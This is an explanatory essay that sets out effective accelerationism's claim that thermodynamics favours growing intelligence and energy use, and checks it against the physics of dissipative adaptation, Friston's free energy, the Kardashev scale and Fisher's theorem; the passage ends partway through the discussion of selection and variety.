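# The "thermodynamic god" of effective accelerationism and its critics

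## What e/acc claims, and where the claim comes from

Effective accelerationism (usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want faster technological and economic growth, especially in AI. The founders give an unusual reason for this. They hold that physics itself favours growing intelligence, markets and energy use, and that people should help the process along. Guillaume Verdon, the Canadian physicist who leads the movement under the name Beff Jezos, calls that process the thermodynamic god, or "thermo god" for short. In a July 2026 exchange on X with roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, he defined it as the physical process that he says produces life and intelligence.

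The phrase is older than that exchange. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), an interview in the libertarian magazine, opens with an earlier post in which Verdon contrasts his side with people who "claim to be building an artificial god". He writes, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." He meant "building" at least partly literally, since his company, Extropic, designs AI hardware that works by thermodynamic fluctuation.

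### The texts and their authors

The ideas took shape in late-night audio rooms on Twitter. Bayeslord, an anonymous co-founder, recalled in a later conversation of the same kind that five to twenty people would be talking at three or four in the morning (diyhpl.us transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). The name was a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. Verdon thought a participant nicknamed Zesty had come up with the name.

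Four pseudonymous authors signed the first post in May 2022: Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle. Jezos announced the movement on Twitter the same month, in what he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". Several users asked what e/acc was, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called its founders "absolutely bonkers", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos and bayeslord alone wrote the fuller argument, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they published on Substack on 10 July 2022. Verdon has since said that he wrote his share in his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic.

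Forbes identified Verdon as Jezos in December 2023. Its reporters matched Verdon's voice in recorded talks with Jezos's voice in the audio rooms. Verdon says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* that they also went through securities filings and his private Facebook account. By the time Forbes identified him, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had put "e/acc" in their profiles.

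Bayeslord has acknowledged that the founding texts are so short because the founders were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, and that making the texts hard to read turned out to give critics less to attack. As a result, the *Notes* present the conclusions of several derivations without showing the derivations.

### Entropy, free energy and dissipation

The argument depends on three terms from thermodynamics, all of which a phone battery can illustrate. A full battery stores roughly 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules. When the battery is empty, all that energy still exists, mostly as heat in the slightly warmer air of the room, but nobody can recharge a phone from warm air.

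Entropy measures what has changed. It counts, on a logarithmic scale, the microscopic arrangements that fit what an observer can see of a system:

S = k ln W

Here W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, which is very small. Energy stored in a battery's chemicals has comparatively few possible arrangements, while the same energy in the random motion of air molecules has vastly more. Releasing 54,000 joules of heat into a room at about 300 kelvin adds 54,000/300 = 180 joules per kelvin of entropy, which multiplies W by e raised to a power of about 10²⁵. That is why the heat does not flow back into the battery. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny fluctuations.

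Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. At fixed temperature and volume, it equals the energy minus the temperature times the entropy, F = E − TS. The charged battery has plenty of free energy, and the warm air has none. Dissipation turns usable energy into heat. Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring from Disorder* (2017) describes the second law in these terms: because dissipation happens everywhere, the universe's capacity to yield useful work keeps shrinking.

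Living things fit this picture. A body stays in its very unlikely state by taking in free energy as food and shedding heat, and the surroundings gain more entropy than the body avoids. Verdon often compares a person with a rock of the same mass, correctly noting that the person produces far more heat. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he also makes the much stronger claim that the universe "wants to produce more entropy" and that life flourishes because it does so. Most of the dispute over e/acc's physics is about whether a real theorem can justify the word "wants".

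### The argument of the *Notes*

Beff Jezos and bayeslord make four kinds of claim without distinguishing them: physics, analogy, forecast and value judgement. Each kind needs different evidence. Their argument, separated into these kinds of claim, is as follows.

1. Matter that an outside source of energy keeps driving rearranges itself so as to extract energy and to preserve and copy its own structure. Life began this way. The authors take the idea from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation. (Physics.)
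2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy. (Physics.)
3. Evolution is a special case, because more copies of an organism get through free energy faster. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale: it finds patterns in the environment that lead to resources. Consciousness appears past some threshold of scale, as "a simple phase transition". (The claim about replication is physics, or could be. The other two are analogies, since the authors name no quantity that anyone could measure on either side of the transition.)
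4. Many agents together make up "meta-organisms", such as companies and states, which compete for resources inside the larger organism of civilisation. (Analogy.)
5. Capitalism is "a form of intelligence", because it moves resources towards whichever meta-organisms are useful to the whole. (Analogy.)
6. Competition beats central control. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Regulators suppress variance, and they work from crude models and partial information, so a controlled society will eventually fall behind an adaptive one. (A theorem about populations, then an analogy, then a forecast.)
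7. The process tends towards a "technocapital singularity". To reach the stars, intelligence will have to move out of biological bodies. Nobody need worry about a superior intelligence that is an unconscious "zombie", because conscious forms will have the thermodynamic advantage. (Forecast.)
8. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. (Value judgement.)

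This chain depends heavily on the word "exponentially". If dissipating futures were only slightly more likely than others, or more likely only under special conditions, we could infer very little about companies or AI from that bias, and the later steps would need their own evidence. Perhaps some of them have it. An economist, for example, can argue that markets find uses for a technology better than ministries do without mentioning entropy.

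The other is that the favoured quantity changes partway through the text. At the start, the universe favours matter that converts free energy to *entropy*. In the later passage about the universe's will, great civilisations convert free energy to *utility*, which is never defined in physical units. A forest fire produces a lot of entropy but little utility. Verdon made the same shift when he spoke to Fridman. He began with the claim that configurations of matter that dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely", and a few minutes later said the laws of physics imply that the future will be "better and grander statistically". If the physics holds, it might imply a "grander" future, but Verdon would need a separate argument to show that the future will be "better".

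### What comes from Nick Land, and what Andreessen left out

Steps 4 to 7 have an older source, the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land, a leading member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, began to describe technology and markets as a single self-reinforcing process, technocapital, that remakes society whether or not anyone wants it to. A footnote in the *Notes* credits him with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Verdon still describes himself as "Landian" in that sense.

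Andreessen summarized Land in the 2023 conversation with the founders. He said that science, technology and finance joined up three or four centuries ago, and that from then on people were producing intelligence outside any single head. On this account, a modern company is already "kind of like a crude AI", and building actual AI is the next stage of the same process. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, then raised Land's less optimistic idea that the machine has its own logic and may not run for humanity's benefit. Andreessen agreed that in Land's world people might be its slaves. Masad said that for e/acc capitalism "keeps giving", and Andreessen replied that "it's actually good".

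E/acc keeps Land's machine but reverses the verdict on it. The *Notes* also add a basis in physics, using a theory that England published in the 2010s, long after Land's founding texts. Citing England lets Verdon present the machine as a late product of the process that made bacteria. Siding with technocapital then looks less like surrender to an alien power and more like loyalty to one's own origins, but only if the physics extends from bacteria to capital markets.

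Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) took much of this to a far larger audience. In it, he credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine", calls the market "a form of intelligence", and calls for a feedback loop between intelligence and energy that drives both "to infinity". He wants everyone to reach rich-country energy consumption, then rich countries to multiply theirs by a thousand, and then everyone else to do the same. The list of "patron saints" at the end starts with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord and also includes Land.

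Andreessen's manifesto argues from human welfare, citing falling prices, higher wages, cheap clean power and fewer deaths from disease and accident. It doesn't mention entropy, thermodynamics, Jeremy England or any will of the universe. Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine "serves us", whereas the *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He closes with a line from the physicist David Deutsch that the future is "open, not predetermined", which sits uneasily with a law of nature that supposedly selects the winning futures. Refuting Verdon's thermodynamics would barely affect Andreessen's case, nor would economic evidence for that case support the thermo god. People who put "e/acc" in their profiles may believe either argument, or neither in any detail.

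### The 2026 restatement

Verdon still makes the case in public. He debated Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), which the venture firm a16z posted. His fullest recent account is in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu at a conference in Berkeley. In the 2022 version of the argument, the universe favoured whatever produced the most entropy, but Verdon now treats persistence, meaning how long a living or lifelike system keeps itself going, as the basic quantity.

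The new argument starts from the claim that genes, ideas, companies and cultures all compete to last. To last, a system has to predict its surroundings well enough to avoid harmful surprises, and as the surroundings grow more complex it has to grow smarter. Prediction and upkeep both require free energy, so the systems that last are those that capture it. Pleasure and pain matter only as a "biased and noisy estimator" of the chance of survival. This is Verdon's reply to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the good is pleasure minus suffering, which he attributes to effective altruists. He argues that a person who maximises the estimator ends up with slot machines and TikTok, and that it is better to maximise the chance of survival itself.

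Verdon proposes measuring progress by free-energy capture, which for a whole civilisation means its place on the Kardashev scale, a ranking by power use. He draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, but in Friston's theory "free energy" is a statistical quantity, an upper limit on how surprising an organism finds its sensations. Organisms minimise that quantity, whereas Verdon's civilisations maximise the thermodynamic free energy they capture. Verdon says the two quantities are correlated, and he is preparing papers with members of Friston's circle that may show how. In conversation he also defines free energy as "energy minus entropy", which leaves out the temperature that multiplies entropy. That is harmless as shorthand, but a framework meant to replace English words with physical quantities needs to use those quantities precisely.

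Verdon also values intelligence, which need not increase with persistence or energy capture. He told Hsu that a human brain runs on 20 watts, while Anthropic's Mythos model needs, at his guess, something like a megawatt, and he clearly admires the brain's efficiency. A ranking by power use alone would put Mythos above the brain. Verdon instead multiplies a civilisation's power by its intelligence per watt to get its total intelligence, which he calls "the ultimate good" in the Manifold transcript. He assumes that persistence, captured energy and total intelligence rise together over a long enough run. Perhaps they do, but evidence could show otherwise.

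Verdon advocates decentralised AI because he thinks the greatest danger is a wide gap in capability between whoever holds the strongest AI and everybody else. He fears a singleton, one system with decisive control, more than many competing systems. He wants open-source models, personal AI that people own and run themselves, and legal protection for both through a First Amendment for synthetic speech and a Second Amendment for computing power. These positions come from the 2022 argument about variance and an ordinary political fear that concentrated power attracts people who abuse it, not from the second law, which has no bearing on who owns the computers.

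He has softened a little on regulation. He used to oppose any centralisation but now accepts that some balance is necessary. He reasons that because so little information reaches the top of a large system, only a few simple instructions should come back down, much as the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He has yet to see an AI proposal that fits this description, and for now he prefers no regulation at all.

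## What the physics of dissipative adaptation shows

The claim in the *Notes* that the universe "exponentially favors" dissipating futures goes back to a real theorem. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks derived an exact rule for matter in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature stays fixed. The rule gives the odds of a process against the same process run backwards. If the process releases heat Q into a bath at temperature T, then

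P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q/kT)

In the reverse process, every particle retraces its path with its velocity flipped. The rule holds even while an outside force does work on the matter, as long as the force also runs backwards in the reverse process. That makes it useful for studying living things, which stay far from equilibrium while alive.

kT is roughly the energy of one random molecular collision, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Suppose a protein changes shape and releases 20kT of heat, about what a cell gets from one molecule of its standard fuel, ATP. The change is e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸, times more likely than its exact reversal. For a process that releases one joule, an everyday amount of heat, the exponent rises from 20 to about 2.4 × 10²⁰.

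The word "exponentially" comes from this rule, which compares a process with its own reversal. The *Notes* instead compare one future with another. A charged phone battery in a drawer holds its charge because chemical barriers make the discharge slow. If exp(Q/kT) gave the odds between rival futures, a short circuit tonight, which would release 54,000 joules of heat, would be overwhelmingly more likely than the battery staying charged. Crooks's rule implies only that the reverse process, a recharge from the warm air, is extremely unlikely.

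Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, credits an anonymous referee with the general point that a path absorbing work is more likely than its reversal, but not necessarily more likely than "completely different routes" that begin in the same place.

### Comparing two futures

England and two colleagues did try to compare rival futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, start with driven matter in some state A and ask whether it will more probably end up in B or in C. They apply Crooks's rule to the change from A to B, averaging over all the microscopic paths that an observer would describe in that way. They do the same for A to C and divide one result by the other. In the 2014 preprint, after some simplifying assumptions (the drive has acted for a long time, for instance), Perunov and colleagues arrive at a sum of four terms:

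ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means "the value for B minus the value for C". A positive total makes B the likelier outcome.

| Term | What it measures | Which outcome gains |
|---|---|---|
| Δ ln Ω | How many microscopic arrangements each outcome covers | The more disordered one |
| ln [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] | How readily each outcome runs back to the start when the drive runs backwards | The one that reverts more easily |
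| ΔΨ | Average heat released on the way, in units of kT | The one that releases more heat |
| −ΔΦ | How far the heat varies from path to path | The one that releases heat more reliably |

The published version groups the terms a little differently. According to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post that checks the e/acc reading against the 2016 paper, the paper's disorder term measures how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, and its heat term counts only work that the drive put in and the matter then dissipated. The terms have the same signs in both versions, and the argument below holds for both.

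The reversal term measures barriers, which is why it favours outcomes that are easier to undo. A low pass between two valleys makes travel easier in both directions, and likewise outcomes that are easy to reverse also tend to be easy to reach.

Of the four terms, only ΔΨ corresponds to the claim in the *Notes*, and the reversal term can easily outweigh it. For example, outcome B might release 10kT more heat than outcome C, while B's reverse path is e¹⁵ times less likely than C's. If disorder and reliability are equal, the terms sum to −15 + 10 = −5, so B is e⁵, or about 148, times less likely than C.

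A particle in a pit with two ways out is enough to produce these numbers. To reach B, it must cross a barrier 15kT high, and it ends up 20kT below where it started. To reach C, it crosses a barrier of only 10kT and ends up 10kT below the start. Thermal jostling carries particles over a barrier at a rate proportional to exp(−height/kT), regardless of the drop on the other side, so the particle's first hop is 148 times as likely to lead to C as to B. Returning requires a climb of 35kT from B but only 20kT from C, which accounts for the factor of e¹⁵.

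The particle does eventually settle in the deeper pit most of the time, and an e/acc supporter might answer that the long run is what counts. But the particle needs about 22,000 times as long to escape from C as it needed to leave the starting pit. Once it settles, it has reached ordinary thermal equilibrium, where low-energy states are more likely and dissipation has stopped, which fits poorly with a philosophy of growth.

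The *Notes* are still partly right about the exponential. If B and C were equally hard to reverse, B would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than C. Perunov and colleagues construct a case of this kind, which they call a contrivance. A particle sits between two equal barriers, and a fast oscillating force moves the left barrier and the left-hand state up and down together, so the barrier to returning is always the same height from either side. If the barriers are 20kT high, a hop to the left is about 22,000 times more likely than a hop to the right when the left barrier is lowest in each cycle. Each of those leftward hops releases 10kT of heat, while hops to the right release none.

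Even in driven systems, much of the heat released contributes nothing to lasting change. Perunov and colleagues point out that a system can absorb work and release it as heat in futile cycles that always end where they began. Fluctuations in that heat cancel its contribution to any lasting change. The researchers therefore explicitly say that their theory does not predict that matter will follow the course that maximises average dissipation.

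### England's hypothesis and his caveats

The four-term equation is close to an accounting identity, and England needed a further assumption to derive a theory of adaptation from it. In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, England (2015) argues that a large collection of particles has so many possible arrangements that many should be equally easy to reach from any starting point. Within that group, the reversal term drops out. The arrangements that form should then tend to have unusual histories, in which the matter absorbed a lot of work from the drive and reliably dissipated it.

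The mechanism resembles a ratchet. Absorbed energy lets matter cross a barrier that thermal motion alone would rarely carry it over. Once that energy has escaped as heat, it is no longer available to carry the matter back. Most changes of shape are random and soon undone, but those that happen while the matter is absorbing and dissipating work tend to last and accumulate.

England calls the idea of a vast, equally accessible set a "speculative hypothesis" that experimenters have to test system by system. He also distinguishes a structure's history from its current behavior. Matter can absorb a lot of work on the way to a state that absorbs very little, and the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". He concludes that dissipation rates need not rise over time. Close to equilibrium, they fall until the system settles into the steady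 state that produces the least entropy, as Ilya Prigogine had found decades earlier.

The e/acc argument in the *Notes* depends on structures that keep capturing energy at a growing rate, whereas England's hypothesis is about the heat released while a structure was forming. A civilisation that burned a lot of fuel and then collapsed would fit the hypothesis about as well as one that spread to other stars.

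Jeremy England avoids words such as "consciousness" and "information" because he finds them too loaded, according to *How Do You Say Life in Physics*, a 2016 profile in Nautilus. Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who build on his theory, use both words freely.

The theory applies only to a system that has a heat bath and an outside drive that can do work on it. A dish of bacteria qualifies if someone keeps it warm and regularly shakes it, and so does the Earth, with sunlight as the drive and cold space as the bath. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the universe as a whole does not qualify, because nothing that we know of drives it from outside. So England's result can't support a claim about what "the universe" favours, although Verdon could limit his claim to planets and lose little that he cares about.

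The same post accepts England's mathematics but questions whether anyone can predict much with it. To say whether life will arise on some planet, a physicist would need a value for the reversal term, which requires detailed knowledge of the planet's chemistry. Anyone who knew that much could study the chemistry directly. This seems right to me for questions about bacteria and far more so for companies, since nobody knows how to estimate the probability that an economy runs backwards.

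England's work has a firmer result about replication. Marsh explains that under England's generalised second law, a change that is e²⁰ times more likely than its reversal must raise total entropy by at least 20k. Bacteria multiply far more readily than they merge back together, so their growth must release a minimum amount of heat. Perunov and colleagues add that for self-replicators, the thermodynamic and Darwinian accounts become the same. The *Notes* draw on this link when they call evolution a special case of dissipative adaptation. But the law sets only a minimum, and a bacterium gains nothing by wasting more heat than that. A strain that copies itself just as fast but wastes less heat uses less energy for the same growth.

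### Beads, simulated chemistry and robots

England's best early evidence came from a tabletop experiment by Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon. They put 40 conducting beads in oil under a strong voltage and tracked how fast they dissipated energy. From a random start, the beads tended to gather into branching structures that carried current better and dissipated energy faster. England also cites silver nanoparticles that clumped under laser light. The clumps absorbed light at wavelengths closer to the laser's 1,064 nanometres than single particles did, which he regards as tentative support.

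Two simulations from his group followed in 2017. In *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, Horowitz and England (2017) simulated a randomly wired chemical network in which only rare combinations of concentrations allowed strong driving. A mixture changing at random should seldom reach those combinations, but over long times the simulated mixtures drifted towards states finely tuned to extremes of the driving. This is the most favourable result for the e/acc reading, since the mixture ends up where the driving is unusually strong. However, Horowitz and England built those combinations into the model, and the result doesn't show how often real environments contain them.

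Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated particles that could bond and separate while a periodic force shook them. The particles formed structures that resonated at the frequency of the shaking, much as a child on a swing goes higher when the pushes come at the right moments. These structures absorbed more work, which helped to stabilise them. Marsh quotes another simulation result from Kachman and colleagues, in which high work absorption also drove an irreversible change, but the final structures, like England's pile of shards, were "less capable of absorbing work than their predecessors".

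By 2021 England and his collaborators were working with a different quantity. For *Low rattling*, Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021) built small robots from three hinged links, each about 5 centimetres long. A single robot can flap its arms but cannot move along the floor, while several inside a ring push one another around. The researchers scrambled three robots with two minutes of random commands, then ran a fixed pattern of arm movements for ten minutes and recorded the positions. They also simulated groups of three and fifteen.

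The three robots kept falling into a few regular "dances". In the simulation, over 99% of the probability gathered in just 0.1% of the accessible states. What picked out those states was low "rattling", which measures how random the group's movement is in response to the drive. For a configuration with rattling R, the long-run probability is roughly proportional to

exp(−γR)

where γ is a constant close to 1 for large, messy systems. The robots move about at random until they reach a configuration where the drive barely scrambles them, and there they tend to stay. When Chvykov and colleagues changed the arm pattern, different dances appeared. When they mixed random moves into the pattern, the order melted away.

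Rattling is different from heat. A group of robots could use a lot of energy moving in a perfectly regular pattern and still rattle very little, so the experiment does not refute dissipative adaptation. But it is the strongest demonstration of driven self-organisation among these studies. Its equation predicts actual frequencies and has no term that favours dissipation. A cosmic purpose derived from that equation would be for people to find a rhythm that disturbs them as little as possible.

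### Three theorems under one name

Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that dissipative adaptation follows from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem has that name. *Statistical Mechanics*, an online textbook essay, lists the three results separately:

- The Crooks theorem gives the odds of a process against its reversal, as above.
- The Jarzynski equality, from 1997, concerns matter that starts at equilibrium and then has work W done on it, at any speed. Over many repeats, the average of exp(−W/kT) equals exp(−ΔF/kT), where ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two equilibrium states. Experimenters can use it to find that difference from fast, wasteful measurements.
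- The fluctuation-dissipation theorem applies close to equilibrium. It connects the spontaneous jitter of a system with its response to a small push. A pollen grain that jiggles in water, for example, also meets drag when something pulls it, and the same molecular collisions cause both.

The mistake in the name is fairly minor, because physicists can derive the other two results from the Crooks theorem under suitable conditions. It also matters less because none of the three results ranks possible futures by how much entropy they produce.

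### Two meanings of free energy

The 2026 version of Verdon's argument leans less on England and more on Karl Friston, whose free energy has an exact formula. An organism senses something, o, and has a guess, q, about the hidden cause, s. Its free energy is

F = −ln p(o) + D

The first part is surprise, which is large when the organism's model gave the sensation a low probability. D measures how far the guess lies from the best one the model allows. Because D is never negative, F is an upper limit on surprise.

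Suppose a bird's model puts the chance of a cat in the bush at 10%, and otherwise there is only wind. A cat makes the leaves rustle 80% of the time, and wind 20%. The leaves rustle, which had a probability of 0.26 under the model, so the surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. If the bird now guesses that a cat is there with probability 50%, F is about 1.43. Changing the guess to 31%, the correct figure on this model, lowers F to 1.35. F is calculated from probabilities here and isn't measured in joules, so lowering it doesn't give the bird any energy to fly.

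Friston's quantity is also called "free energy" because it too can be written as an average "energy" minus an entropy, with the negative logarithm of a probability in the role of energy. It has no temperature term, so Verdon's shorthand of "energy minus entropy" happens to be right for Friston's quantity.

Verdon links the two quantities through the fuel that prediction needs, and work on Friston's side of the literature gives this link some support. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) describes systems that keep their structure while obeying the second law "exceptionally well", and treats stable structure as a special case of dissipation. Rolf Landauer also showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

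The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is too small to lend much support to Verdon's argument. At Landauer's limit, the 20 watts that a human brain uses would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits every second, far more than the number of signals its neurons send. Real brains and computers use so much more than the minimum that one system can predict much better than another on the same power, or equally well on far less. Verdon's planned papers with Friston's colleagues would have to show that better prediction generally leads to greater energy capture, and under what conditions. It doesn't always, as a hedgehog can get through the winter by staying under a pile of leaves, where very little happens that could surprise it, and using as little energy as it can.

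## What energy use, entropy and selection show in the world

Verdon measures progress on a scale that anyone can check. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised it in 1964, while estimating how strong a radio signal another civilisation could send. He sorted civilisations by the power they use. Type I was roughly humanity as it then stood, at 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II commands the output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III that of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. The astronomer Carl Sagan later spaced the types ten orders of magnitude apart, which gives a continuous scale:

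K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. On this version Type I means 10¹⁶ watts, 2,500 times Kardashev's own figure.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, 1.7% more than the year before. That is an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or K = 0.73 on the Kardashev scale, as Gurses (2026) calculates in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives a preferred value of 0.67, and a range of 0.55 to 0.76 under slightly different definitions.

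A Type I civilisation would use about 526 times as much power as ours does now. At 2% growth a year, reaching that level would take ln 526 / ln 1.02, or about 316 years. At last year's rate of 1.7%, it would take about 370. *The Search for Technosignatures* extrapolates from growth since 1975 and gives a date of around 2500.

Heat might become a problem first. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) plots how much the planet would warm if energy use grew by 1 to 3% a year. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10¹⁶ watts comes to about 20 watts per square metre, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add much less heat than fusion plants, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight they capture anyway. Verdon would move much of the computing to a Dyson swarm, a fleet of solar-powered satellites around the Sun.

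The record so far fits e/acc fairly well. According to the Energy Institute, energy demand grew six-fold over 75 years, or about 2.4% a year. But the world economy grew 14-fold, so each joule now supports more than twice as much output. Most of the energy came from fossil fuels, and a single civilisation using up a stock of coal and oil would show the same curve whether or not physics favoured growth in general. The growth rate also varies. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) compares six decades of data with Kardashev's assumption of steady 1% growth and finds that they diverge substantially.

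### Following the Kardashev gradient

In the Manifold interview, Verdon's career advice to young people is to "follow the Kardashev gradient", meaning that they should work out which available action would raise civilisation's K the most, and take it. He gives the example of leaving his own secure career in quantum computing to build AI chips that use far less energy.

The example is awkward because a chip that does the same work on less power lowers P. It raises K only if cheaper computing increases demand enough to raise total power use. That may well happen. Gurses finds that the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, yet data centres drew an average of 55 gigawatts of electricity in 2025. Verdon's bet could be right, but it is a bet about demand for computing, and nobody can find the gradient without making a prediction about that demand.

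K measures only how much power a civilisation uses, so it leaves out efficiency. Since 1950 that power has grown by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, which raised K by 0.08, while nearly all of the improvement in computing came from efficiency. *Kardashev's Conundrum* points out that a civilisation that wastes its energy ranks the same as one that computes with it. According to the Energy Institute, two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. Replacing every petrol car with an electric one would therefore lower humanity's K.

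As a repair, Gurses proposes an index that adds a second number, B, for efficiency, to K. Both numbers are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, and the index closely resembles Verdon's product of power and intelligence per watt. For today's computer chips B is −0.78, which puts humanity at about −0.05 on the index. But the index counts operations that set one bit of matter to a chosen value, so a spam campaign and a proof of a theorem score the same if they use the same number of operations. Verdon still has no unit for the intelligence in his product.

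### Sunlight, planets and black holes

The older version of the claim, that the universe favours whatever produces the most entropy, is easier to test. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* starts with a thought experiment in which a barrier around a single tree and its soil lets only radiation through. The leaves turn a little of the incoming sunlight into sugar, the tree later burns the sugar, and all the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, bare soil would turn the same sunlight into heat directly. The tree uses some of the energy along the way but hardly changes the total heat produced. With no room for seedlings, it eventually dies and rots.

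The post then compares Earth with Mercury, which is smaller but so much closer to the Sun that the two planets catch about the same amount of sunlight. Both turn it into heat, but only Earth has life.

This comparison needs a correction, because heat carries away more entropy when it leaves at a lower temperature. Earth radiates at about 255 kelvin and Mercury's day side at roughly 540, so on a rough calculation Earth produces about three-quarters more entropy. Earth is cooler largely because it is farther from the Sun, though an e/acc supporter might count the extra entropy in life's favour. The Moon is a fairer control because it is at the same distance from the Sun as Earth. It absorbs about 89% of the sunlight that reaches it, against 70% for Earth, but its hot day side radiates at a higher temperature. These differences nearly cancel, so the Moon and Earth produce entropy at about the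 same rate for each square metre of sunlight they intercept.

Plants do change how much sunlight the ground absorbs, which e/acc could offer as a reply. Pale desert sand reflects perhaps 38% of the light and a forest about 15%, so a forest planted on sand would dissipate about a third more energy than the bare sand. But dark, wet soil absorbs as much as a forest, and open ocean absorbs more than either. Whether life adds to dissipation therefore depends on what was there before it, which makes the effect too unreliable to support a law that life is favoured because it dissipates energy.

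Earth absorbs over 6,000 times as much power from the Sun as civilisation uses. If clouds reflected an extra 0.01% of incoming sunlight, that would cancel the heat from every power station, car and data centre.

For the universe as a whole, Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, added up the contributions, in units of Boltzmann's constant k:

| Component | Entropy (k) |
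|---|---|
| Cosmic event horizon | 2.6 × 10¹²² |
| Supermassive black holes | 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Black holes left by stars | 6 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Light, mostly from the early universe | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Neutrinos from the early universe | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Dark matter | 2 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 1 × 10⁸¹ |

Egan and Lineweaver count the entropy of the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light sent today will never reach Earth, separately from the rest. In *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024) lower the figure for supermassive black holes to about 9 × 10¹⁰¹, but the largest contributors stay in the same order. Living things have no separate entry. According to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, bacteria would have to double 223 times, which takes about three days, to match the stars alone. By then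 the colony would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

Black holes dominate because their entropy grows with the square of their mass M:

S = 4πkGM² / ħc

G is the gravitational constant, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Dropping a kilogram into a black hole of one solar mass adds about 10⁴⁷ k of entropy. Burning a kilogram of food releases about 17 million joules, which at 300 kelvin adds about 4 × 10²⁷ k. The increase from the black hole is more than 10¹⁹ times larger, and it would be larger still with a heavier black hole.

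Verdon could answer that almost nothing on Earth can reach a black hole, so life may still be the best dissipator available. That is a sensible claim about some planets, and chemistry could support it case by case, but it no longer covers the universe as a whole. It is also hard to reconcile with what he told Hsu in the Manifold interview, that the arrow of progress is tied to the "generalized second law of thermodynamics". In cosmology, that name refers to the law Egan and Lineweaver use, which includes the entropy of black holes and horizons in the total. Life's contribution to that total is negligible. If Verdon meant England's extension of the second law instead, that extension sets only a minimum on the heat that replication releases.

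### Fisher's theorem and the case for variety

Selection gives e/acc better support, because it works on anything that copies itself, however little entropy the copying produces. The *Notes* rely on a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form, several types each multiply at their own constant rate r. The faster types take a growing share of the population, so the average rate rises, and it rises at a speed equal to the variance:

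d(average r)/dt = variance of r

Suppose half of a population grows at 1% a year and half at 3%. The average growth rate is 2% and the variance is 0.0001, so the average starts to rise by 0.01 percentage points a year. If everyone grew at 2%, the average wouldn't rise.

Fisher's full theorem is narrower than the version in the *Notes*. It counts only the variance in fitness that offspring reliably inherit, and it covers only the change in fitness due to selection, with the environment held fixed. Harmful mutations, a worsening climate or better competitors can therefore lower a population's actual fitness without contradicting the theorem.

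Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress by suppressing variance. But variance in fitness is different from variety. Fifty equally profitable phone makers offer plenty of variety but have no variance in fitness. Adding a few hopeless firms would raise the variance and lower average fitness. Selection also uses up variance. In the example above, the 3% type ends up with almost the whole population, and average fitness then stops rising unless something else supplies new types. In a market, new types come mostly from people starting companies, and sometimes from a regulator breaking up a monopoly.

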